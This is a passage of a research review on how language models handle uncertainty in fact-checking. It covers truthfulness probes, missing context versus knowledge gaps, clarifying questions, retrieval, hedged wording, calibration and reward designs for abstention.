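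The chat version replied "true" or "false" for about half of the invented cities, although sAwMIL found a distinct signal for nearly all of them. The base model seems to do better when asked, but it also replied "neither" to about 40% of the statements about real cities.

### How much of the gain comes from the third class?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. When they trained sAwMIL on one dataset and tested it on the other two, it averaged between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the training dataset. The mean-difference probe averaged between 0.21 and 0.43.

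The figures for sAwMIL, like selective accuracy, leave out the statements on which it abstained. Over all statements, its averages were 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81. A simpler three-way SVM, which used only the last token and never abstained, averaged 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77. When training and test statements came from the same dataset, the SVM scored slightly higher, at roughly 0.97, 0.82 and 0.89 against 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87 for sAwMIL.

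Most of the improvement over two-way probes therefore seems to come from adding a third class. Selecting tokens matters when the probe isn't told where the claim ends. In that setting the SVM's averages on new datasets fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's didn't change.

Other studies disagree about how well truthfulness probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they generalise well, and that simple probes are enough when a model represents truth distinctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the result depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of those facts, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A high score on sentences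 like the training data is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth in general.

### Are true and false opposites?

The directions that sAwMIL found for truth and falsehood had a cosine similarity clearly above −1, the value expected if the two were opposite ends of one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent true and false as related but separate concepts.

The classifiers' training could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a single axis. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites, and invented statements differ along a second dimension. The classifier for "true" has to separate (1, 0) from both other points, and the direction that gives the widest gap is (1, −1). For the "false" classifier, that direction is (−1, −1). These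 two directions are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. A fairer test would compare directions from classifiers that hadn't been trained to exclude invented statements.

### Does the model use these directions?

A probe may find a pattern that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers steered the models by shifting their activations along a probe's direction just before the word that makes the claim true or false. After "The city of Riga is in", they measured how the shift changed the log-probabilities of "Latvia" and of a random alternative. If reversing the shift changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.9 and that of the alternative by 0.3, the effect specific to the correct word is 0.6. They divided this effect by the residual variation to make models comparable.

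| Direction | Average effect at the stronger dose | 95% confidence interval | Significant in how many of 48 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 |
| Three-way SVM, "true" | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 |

sAwMIL clearly beats the mean-difference probe, but its lead over TTPD is well within the margin of error. TTPD also fails badly on invented cities, so a direction can influence a model's output without giving sensible verdicts on unknown statements. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a consistent shift away from the correct word would count too.

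For sAwMIL, the researchers steered only along the direction for "true", so the experiment provides no evidence that models use the "neither" signal when they answer.

### A knowledge gap or an unfamiliar name?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names to stand in for a knowledge gap. They chose simple statements whose truth doesn't depend on context, so their data include nothing like the senator's claim. They acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether their "neither" statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. The probe hasn't been tested on real knowledge gaps or on missing context, so we don't yet know whether it can tell them apart.

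sAwMIL may simply be detecting unfamiliar names when it labels a statement "neither". If the label marked a lack of support, it should also appear for real facts that a small model doesn't know, and the medicines dataset must have included many of these. Yet across all 16 models and three datasets, sAwMIL called at most 4% of real statements "neither", compared with at least 94% of invented ones. For the chat version of Gemma 7B, it labelled 58% of the true statements about medicines correctly and abstained on 35%, but called only 1% "neither". Gaps in knowledge about real medicines seem to have led to abstentions and errors instead.

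The training data made this more likely. The researchers trained the classifier for "neither" with every real statement as a counterexample, whether or not the model knew the fact. This is a form of the assumption, which they themselves criticise, that human labels reflect a model's knowledge. They also removed real medicines and diseases whose names didn't occur in common collections of text, which made the real names easier to distinguish from the invented ones.

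In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions inside models that indicate whether a model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about. Steering along these directions made a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't know. This signal can help detect some knowledge gaps, but a model may recognise a senator's name without knowing how that senator voted.

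sAwMIL's success on new datasets doesn't settle the matter, since all three datasets use invented names and a detector of unfamiliar names would transfer as well. Fictional places offer a better test because their names are familiar. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which they also count as neither true nor false in the real world. They then had 21 models treat either fictional or invented statements as true, and counted how many real truths the models stopped accepting. In one version of the experiment they retrained a probe with the changed labels, and in another they put 100 of the statements into the prompt.

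The invented statements were generally more disruptive, especially in the prompts, where models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. Familiarity therefore affects how models handle statements with the same "neither" label. The experiment doesn't show how a probe trained only on invented names would classify statements about Bikini Bottom. Classifying them as "true" or "false" would be strong evidence that the probe detects unfamiliar names.

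Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, interpret sAwMIL's three classes as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They measure how often a model keeps a belief when it also considers other statements that it doesn't reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about how firmly a model holds a claim, but it isn't direct evidence that "neither" means suspended belief, because the finding is about claims the probe had already classified as true.

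### Probes for missing context

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a signal closer to missing context, a direction that shows whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. This avoids the problem of invented names, since a passage about familiar people can still lack the answer. But the probe has only two classes, "answerable" and "unanswerable". It could flag an insufficient passage even when the model can answer from its training, and it has no label for a complete question that the model can't answer.

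Liu and colleagues trained probes with the same two classes on maths problems. They used 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a topic. Testing the probes on Olympiad problems that are complete but too hard for the model would show whether they detect a missing condition or only the model's failure to make progress.

Probes also have to work when the prompt doesn't ask the model to look for a problem, because most prompts in truthfulness tests ask only for a verdict. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, derives a direction from prompts that ask whether a question is answerable. It then tests whether the same direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions when the model is only told to answer.

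A probe for uncertainty attribution would need separate classes for missing context and knowledge gaps, with examples that differ in little else. "The senator said the earth is flat" could be paired with a version that names the senator and the speech. For knowledge gaps, researchers could use real facts and test each model on them, so that the Bissau sentence counts as a gap only for models that haven't learned where the city is. If familiar and unfamiliar names were equally common in every class, a probe couldn't separate the classes by name familiarity alone.

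## Supplying missing context by asking or searching

When a model correctly reports that context is missing, the statement still has to be judged. A system can get the missing detail by asking the user or searching the web. Searching spares the user the trouble, but the missing detail is often what the system needs in order to search. To check whether "the senator" said the earth is flat, for example, it needs the senator's name. Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The claim about Bissau can be searched directly because it contains all the necessary search terms.

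### Deciding whom to ask

Orlovskiy and colleagues categorized the information missing from the 1,030 LIAR-New statements labelled Hard or Impossible. They read the statements, counted the words GPT-4 used when it named what was missing, and arrived at five categories plus "other". Three people then sorted every statement by its most important piece of missing information, and 97.2% fell into the five named categories.

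| What is missing | Example from their prompt | Question for the user | Share they would send to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker or person | "A nurse claims COVID is a hoax." | Which nurse? | 55% |
| Location | "Wages have gone up faster than inflation." | Which country? | 77% |
| Subject or textual context | "The vaccine has shown to have negative effects." | Which vaccine? | 48% |
| Picture, video or audio | "An image shows a map of Iran." | Can you provide the image? | 94% |
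| Date or period | "New York has the lowest crime rate in the country." | When did somebody say this? | 41% |

Their rule is to ask only when the verdict depends on the detail and the system has no other way to get it. For example, the system should ask who said "We need filibuster reform, and I've always been very clear about that", because thousands of people could have said it. Another statement, that CBS News reported two more arrests after "the Buffalo shooting", doesn't identify the shooting, but a search of CBS reports probably would.

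Three of the researchers sorted a sample of 100 statements by hand to produce the last column, so each percentage is based on a few dozen statements at most. Only missing pictures and recordings nearly always required asking a question. For the other categories, the choice between asking and searching depended on what else the statement contained.

The rule assumes the user knows who spoke, where and when. This is reasonable for someone who has just watched the speech, but people also check claims that reached them third-hand. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, gives the example of a patient who wrote online that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues". Annotators kept disagreeing about what such claims meant, and settling the disagreements required knowing what the patient intended, which someone who only forwards the post can't supply.

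### One model asks and another plays the user

To test whether asking helps, Orlovskiy and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4. The first read a statement, picked the category of the missing information and wrote a question. The second played the user. It could see the PolitiFact article but was instructed to answer only the question and to give only the kinds of detail a user might know. The first copy then used the answer to judge the statement.

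| What GPT-4 received | Could it abstain? | Statements given a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | Yes | 16.70% | 91.28% | 71.76 |
| Speaker, place and date, without asking | Yes | 20.09% | 91.79% | 79.60 |
| The answer to its question | Yes | 22.72% | 91.03% | 85.43 |
| The whole article, without the rating | Yes | 69.41% | 99.16% | 96.71 |
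| The statement alone | No | 93.49% | 79.44% | 56.54 |
| The answer to its question | No | 90.30% | 81.10% | 68.90 |

The paper describes the third column as the share of statements that GPT-4 "resolved", meaning that it judged them accurately and without uncertainty. But when GPT-4 had to choose, this share was higher than its accuracy, so the column must show the share of statements on which GPT-4 gave a definite verdict, whether right or wrong.

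The reported 36% improvement in resolution is relative. Coverage rose from 16.70% to 22.72%, a gain of 6 percentage points, or about 62 statements. GPT-4 still abstained on more than three quarters of all the statements.

The gain in macro F1 is larger, even though accuracy didn't change. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4's correct "true" verdicts rose from about 7 to about 34, and its correct "false" verdicts from about 150 to about 179. So GPT-4 had hardly ever confirmed a true claim when it was given only the statement. This comparison is less certain because the scores are for different sets of statements. In the two forced rows, which cover nearly the same statements, macro F1 rose by 12 points and accuracy by less than 2.

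One likely reason so many statements stayed unresolved is that GPT-4 can lack the knowledge to judge a statement even after the user supplies the missing context. If the user says who wants filibuster reform, for example, GPT-4 still has to know what that person said about the filibuster in earlier years. Most of its training data also predated the statements. In addition, GPT-4 asked only one question per statement, although some statements lacked several details. The article supplied the evidence as well as the context, so the gap between 22.72% and 69.41% doesn't show how much GPT-4 could have gained by asking better questions.

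Even when given the article, GPT-4 gave no verdict on 31% of statements. Some of its 0.5 replies may again have meant "half true", since about a quarter of LIAR-New statements have one of PolitiFact's three middle ratings.

The quality of the questions improved more clearly. Two raters read questions about 100 random statements without knowing which method had produced each question. They thought a user could answer 89% of the category-based questions and 51% of those from a generic prompt. For a claim that police arrest someone for marijuana possession every 37 seconds, GPT-4 asked for the source when given the generic prompt, but asked which country the claim was about when given the category-based one.

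The tests used a simulated user instead of real people, and it gave away information that most real users wouldn't have. One claim linked a four-year-old's death to vaccines. When asked vaguely whether it had a specific case in mind, the simulated user named the child and added that the cause was pneumonia, which settles the claim. The category-based question drew out only the name, but that method also elicited too much information on another claim. When GPT-4 asked for the date of California's supposed "bacon ban", the simulated user also explained which law was behind the nickname and that a judge had delayed its enforcement. Few people who needed the claim checked would know that, so the macro F1 of 85.43 probably overstates performance with real users.

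### Handing over the finished fact-check

Pelrine and colleagues had earlier put the PolitiFact article in the prompt without a clarifying question, using all of LIAR-New. GPT-4's macro F1 was 98.6 with PolitiFact's verdict left in the article and 90.7 with the verdict removed. The March 2023 version scored 78.7 without the verdict, 10 points above its score when forced to answer without the article.

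Pelrine and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic because the test assumes that a search will always find the right article, which may not exist for a new claim. If the article includes its verdict, the model only has to repeat it. Even with the verdict removed, the article still contains the work of a journalist who has identified the speaker, found the picture and weighed the evidence. A high score therefore shows that GPT-4 can follow a fact-check, but not whether it previously lacked context or knowledge. Pelrine and colleagues also point out that 90.7 is not an upper limit, since they used a simple prompt and a single source.

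### When the search finds too little

An ordinary search may return passages that don't settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a system can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether context was sufficient, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items.

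Models abstained less often when given the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that search alone may not fix overclaiming. When the passages were insufficient, models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, often from what they had learned in training, so abstaining on all such questions would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency rating and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised selective accuracy by 2–10%.

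Passages can also be insufficient when the question isn't missing any context. One of their questions asks whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. This question is complete, and a better search could settle it. Another asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, and no search can reveal which cast member the user meant. Both can be rated "insufficient", so a system with only this rating can't determine whether to search again or ask the user.

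Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) found in *Know Or Not* that passages can make a model abstain more often. They wrote 331 questions about government policies in Singapore and withheld the one entry that answered each question. GPT-4o abstained on 1.8% of questions with no passages, 40.2% with five related passages, and 60.7% when also told to rely strictly on the passages. The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Joren and colleagues' results, since even the basic prompt told GPT-4o to cite its sources and to report when it found nothing relevant. About two thirds of the answers it did give under the strict prompt were mostly incorrect. Searching afterwards was a poor safeguard, since a version of Gemini with web search accepted 59% of the mostly incorrect answers across all the set-ups as factual.

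Search can also make a model less likely to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested GPT-4.1 and older models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on whether the user means the film from 1982, 1999 or 2014. Adding Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Without the passages, no model had asked for it on more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions. A passage about one film gives the model an answer but doesn't show which film the user meant.

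Longer searches don't solve this. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied three research agents, one of them using GPT-5.4, that run many searches and write a report with the results. After the researchers removed details such as the period or population from questions, the agents drew their search terms less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training. The reports met fewer of the criteria for the original questions, but for the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the citations would therefore not show a reader that a report covers the wrong period.

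The same study shows what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and often rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a time or place, 37% lacked a technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Three people are a small sample, but no experimenter constructed these omissions.

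### Asking instead of assuming

Current models seldom ask for missing context on their own. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. For a controlled test, they wrote two vaguer versions of each of 250 complete queries, one that obscured the user's goal and one that also removed details.

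| Model | Asked when the goal was obscured | Asked when details were missing too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Answering without asking is sometimes defensible. One of their examples obscures the goal by changing "summarize this article into five bullet points" to "work on this article, five bullet points", and most people would still write a summary. It is harder to defend when the request is also missing the details.

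A missing detail can be hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a request that omits a fact looks complete, unlike an ambiguous request, which contains its competing readings. It adds that a model can fill in the missing value without saying so. For example, the claim that Israel had vaccinated half its population looks complete, but its truth depends on the date.

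A model's stated confidence is an unreliable signal of when it should ask a clarifying question. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), researchers removed more and more of the context that questions depended on. In one subset, accuracy fell to 0.05 while the model's confidence was still 0.52. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's possible answers are, followed the loss of accuracy much more closely.

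Telling a model to ask for missing information can make it ask more often almost regardless of whether anything is missing. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues prompted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to do so, it asked about 38.4% and 47.2% of the two kinds of vague query, but also about 42.8% of the complete ones. Training worked far better. They rewarded questions that recovered missing details or led to a better final answer, and the trained model asked about 88.4% and 91.2% of the vague queries and only 5.2% of the complete ones.

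That skill carried over only partly to AmbigQA, whose ambiguous questions came from real searches. The trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of them, up from 1.1%. It may have learned to spot the particular kind of vagueness the researchers created. Their simulated user also supplied a detail whenever the model asked for it. The researchers acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse, so the results are probably an upper limit.

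### Asking for the right thing

A model that asks must also pick a question whose answer would help. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to say how many are left. The useful question is how many she had at the start, since the problem already says how many she ate. The model picks its question from a list, so a program can mark the choice.

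The best models of early 2025 chose the right question to ask on more than 90% of school maths problems, but on no more than about 50% of logic puzzles and planning problems. Those were harder partly because they offered an average of about 40 questions to choose from. Li and colleagues then kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Accuracy rose on planning but hardly changed on logic, where GPT-4o stayed at about 27%. So a model that can use a fact may still fail to identify it as the one it needs. On the planning problems, models also rarely chose "not sure" when they had the option.

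In fact-checking, some missing details aren't worth asking about. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. A system needn't ask which press conference a senator spoke at, for example, if the verdict is the same for each one. This test can't always be applied in advance, because sometimes the gap becomes apparent only after the search for evidence. A system could first search under the two or three most likely interpretations of the claim, and ask only if they lead to different verdicts.

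### What happens after people answer

Most of this work uses simulated users, who can't show how a question affects the person answering it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each person judged three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

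| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They accepted both good and bad responses more often, but told them apart about as well, since the gap in acceptance was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. They accepted a faulty response more often when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%).

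The questions were about taste, and the researchers assembled the responses from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, so the figures may not apply to fact-checking. Still, someone who has just told a fact-checking system which senator they mean may take its verdict on trust, even though the name only makes the statement checkable and doesn't give the model any more information about whether it is true.

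### False answers and useless details

Users can also be wrong. If someone misremembers who gave a speech, the model will judge a different claim from the one they heard. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters trivia questions, along with passages rewritten to support a plausible wrong answer. On many questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage, it now answered mostly wrongly, and its measured uncertainty stayed low. One model, told that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, named him as president with stronger internal scores than it had given its answer from memory.

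The false information came from passages, but a user's reply enters the prompt in much the same way. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests the two risks separately, using some queries that lack a detail and others that include a wrong claim the user states confidently. A model could do well on the first kind by asking readily and still fail the second by accepting whatever the user says. A fact-checking tool could guard against this by searching for the user's answer before relying on it. If the user supplies a name, the tool can look for the speech, and failing to find it is a reason to doubt the name.

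Correct details can also make an evaluation worse if they are irrelevant to the claim. One statement that Orlovskiy and colleagues used is that the president of Ukraine owns a $35 million home in Florida. GPT-4 rated the claim false after its question about which president was meant got the answer Volodymyr Zelenskyy. It answered 0.5 when it instead received a list of names, places and dates from the article, including the years of two leaks of financial documents.

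*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text made models do worse on some questions and better on others, even where overall accuracy looked stable. More reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Extra text can also raise a model's confidence for no good reason. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers showed a model identical, partly finished reasoning with and without additional context and asked how confident it was. On average, it reported more confidence with the extra context.

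## Reducing confident errors

Asking the user and searching both depend on some sign of doubt. If a model is confident that Bissau is in Congo, nothing prompts it to do either. Making it ask anyway wouldn't help, because the sentence already names the city and the country, and a user who wants the claim checked probably doesn't know the answer. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that a model with search tools can look up almost any fact, but needs some awareness of its own uncertainty to decide when to look.

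Making the model more cautious in general, by telling it to answer only when it is confident or by withholding its least confident answers, removes hesitant right answers before confident errors. On LIAR-New, when GPT-4 could answer 0.5, it lost more than two right verdicts for each error it avoided.

### What it costs to withhold errors

The size of this loss depends on discrimination, and good calibration doesn't prevent it. To show this, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.71. In this simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

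That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and decline 59, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. Under the simulation's distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at very high confidence.

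Better discrimination preserves more of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the same cut in errors also removes about 28% of the right answers, and this loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

They conjecture that models may never separate their right answers from their errors perfectly. As evidence, they plot 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while others avoided errors by declining often, and none combined high accuracy with few errors. Later models may be getting closer. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Those figures don't show how many right answers it withheld, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from telling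 right answers from errors better and how much from knowing more.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that a model answer even when it is uncertain, and word each answer to match its internal uncertainty. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, the reader would then still get the 60 correct ones and would know to check all 100.

They measure internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

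confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict this one

Suppose a model places Bissau in Guinea-Bissau six times out of ten and in Congo the other four. Its confidence in Guinea-Bissau is 0.6. Another language model then estimates how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, judging only by its wording. "Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau" might score 0.95, and "Bissau is probably in Guinea-Bissau, but I'm not sure" might score 0.65. The match between wording and confidence is

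faithfulness = 1 − |score for wording − confidence|

averaged over the claims in a reply. Here it is 0.65 for the flat statement and 0.95 for the hedged one. After averaging evenly across confidence levels, a model whose wording had nothing to do with its confidence would score 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

This goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors because the wording has to match only the model's own state, not the world. But it leaves some confident errors in place. Gemma 3 wrongly named "The Gangster" as Walter Matthau's first film every time, so its measured confidence would be 1 and a flat assertion would be perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and concede that only more knowledge can fix them. Even more knowledge may not be enough, since *HACK* found confident errors on facts that models had already stored.

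This measure can also fail to detect missing context. A model that always assumes "the senator" is the same person will give the same verdict each time and appear confident. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a single confidence score isn't enough, because a model has to identify the source of its uncertainty to choose between "It depends on what you meant by X" and "I do not recall X".

### Is hedging the right goal?

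Some researchers believe that models represent truth internally and that better probes will eventually extract it, which would make hedging less necessary. Yona and colleagues consider this worth pursuing, but doubt that one representation of truth covers both rare and common facts. They cite the poor record of truthfulness probes on new kinds of data, and an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate rule-breaking but not hallucinations. Neither result rules out a better probe, but both support working on hedging in the meantime, since models already have usable confidence signals.

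Users may also prefer decisive answers, which could be one reason that training on human preferences produces them. Hedging needn't be intrusive, since the proposal doesn't cover creative writing and a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the whole response. But users may still choose a model that doesn't hedge, which would give companies a commercial reason to train models to sound sure.

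A third objection is that work on hedging will take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. This seems the weakest objection, because companies already have strong incentives to add knowledge, and even a more knowledgeable model will get questions that its knowledge doesn't cover.

### Three levels of reward

If developers teach a model to express doubt by training it on fixed examples of "I don't know", some of those examples will be about facts the model already knows or learns later in training. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by basing rewards on the model's current answers.

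*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and trains the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely. Abstaining is above average if a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, but below average if right answers outnumber wrong ones. With an error penalty of 1, the model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

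They trained two small models on factual questions, with and without retrieved passages, and tested them on four question sets. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model and setting | Before training: right / wrong | Rewarded only for being right: right / wrong | Three-level reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
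| Llama 3.1 8B, with passages | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passages | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with passages | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no passages | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

With the three-level reward, accuracy was higher than the untrained models' in one setting and 1 to 4 percentage points lower in the others. The middle column shows models the researchers trained with the same method but with the same reward for abstentions as for errors. Compared with these, the three-level reward produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers, but 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. It gives the better model in every setting if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 points.

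The method targets knowledge gaps. Its only form of abstention is "I don't know", so the reward doesn't train a model to recognise that a name or date is missing. It may also do less for true-or-false statements than these averages suggest, because a penalty of 1 never makes abstaining worthwhile with only two possible answers. The results on questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?" fit this. Llama's abstention rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6% on these questions, but from about 8% to 24% on the whole test set. Errors on these questions still fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because the model got more of them right.

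### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

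A model can't gain from this reward by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every calibration score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, would earn more.

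To vary the uncertainty, the researchers took questions that require two paragraphs of evidence and removed none, one or both of the paragraphs. After training on 20,000 of these questions, Qwen2.5 7B was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a version rewarded only for correctness. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. On six other datasets, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so the first model was better calibrated there too, though still not well.

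However, its AUROC on the original task was only 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, so a real model can also combine excellent calibration with moderate discrimination. In the same experiment, the probabilities that the correctness-only model assigned to the words of its answers had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72 but were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.36.

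The confidence score reflects both missing evidence and gaps in what the model has learned, without distinguishing them. The experiment removes a paragraph but leaves the questions complete, so it doesn't show whether confidence would fall for a claim that is itself incomplete, such as the one about the unnamed senator. The model always answers, so it can abstain needlessly only if someone sets a confidence cut-off. With an AUROC of 0.69, any strict cut-off would withhold many right answers.

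### Rewarding a model for stopping when something is missing

The reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues designed is mainly for missing context. It is based on their finding that reasoning models often identify missing information early, then carry on reasoning. If a response has n sentences of reasoning and sentence k is the first to mention that something is missing, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

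where "correct" is 1 for a right answer to a complete question or an abstention on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is 0. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 12 earns about 0.92. If it abstains only after sentence 40, it earns about 0.63. A correct response always earns more than an incorrect one, so a model can't gain by stopping early with the wrong reply.

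The new reward raised the abstention rate on incomplete or otherwise unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 points across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points and made the reasoning 44% shorter. A simpler reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so the main advantage of the new reward is shorter reasoning. Penalising length directly lowered accuracy by 9 points.

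This reward gives a model no reason to admit a knowledge gap. When a question includes all the context needed to answer it, "I don't know" counts as incorrect, just like a wrong answer, so guessing can only increase the reward. A model trained this way could get better at asking for missing context, such as which senator the user means, and still make confident factual errors, such as saying that Bissau is in Congo.

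About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have been correct about 60% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured needless abstention for one model, Qwen3 4B. It declined 18.4% of answerable questions after training, compared with 33.3% when they instead used Liu and colleagues' method of monitoring activations. They don't report the rate for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training raised or lowered it.

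It is concerning that some of their models became less accurate with further training. On complete school maths problems, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 95.4% after 20 training steps to 76.2% after 200. Two other models also lost about 20 points between an early version and the final one. Either needless abstention or wrong answers could have caused these drops, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

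### Complete problems that are too hard

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models on maths problems that all had answers, so the only good reason to abstain was that a problem was beyond the model's ability, which counts here as a knowledge gap. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention c, a value between 0 and 1, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above c.

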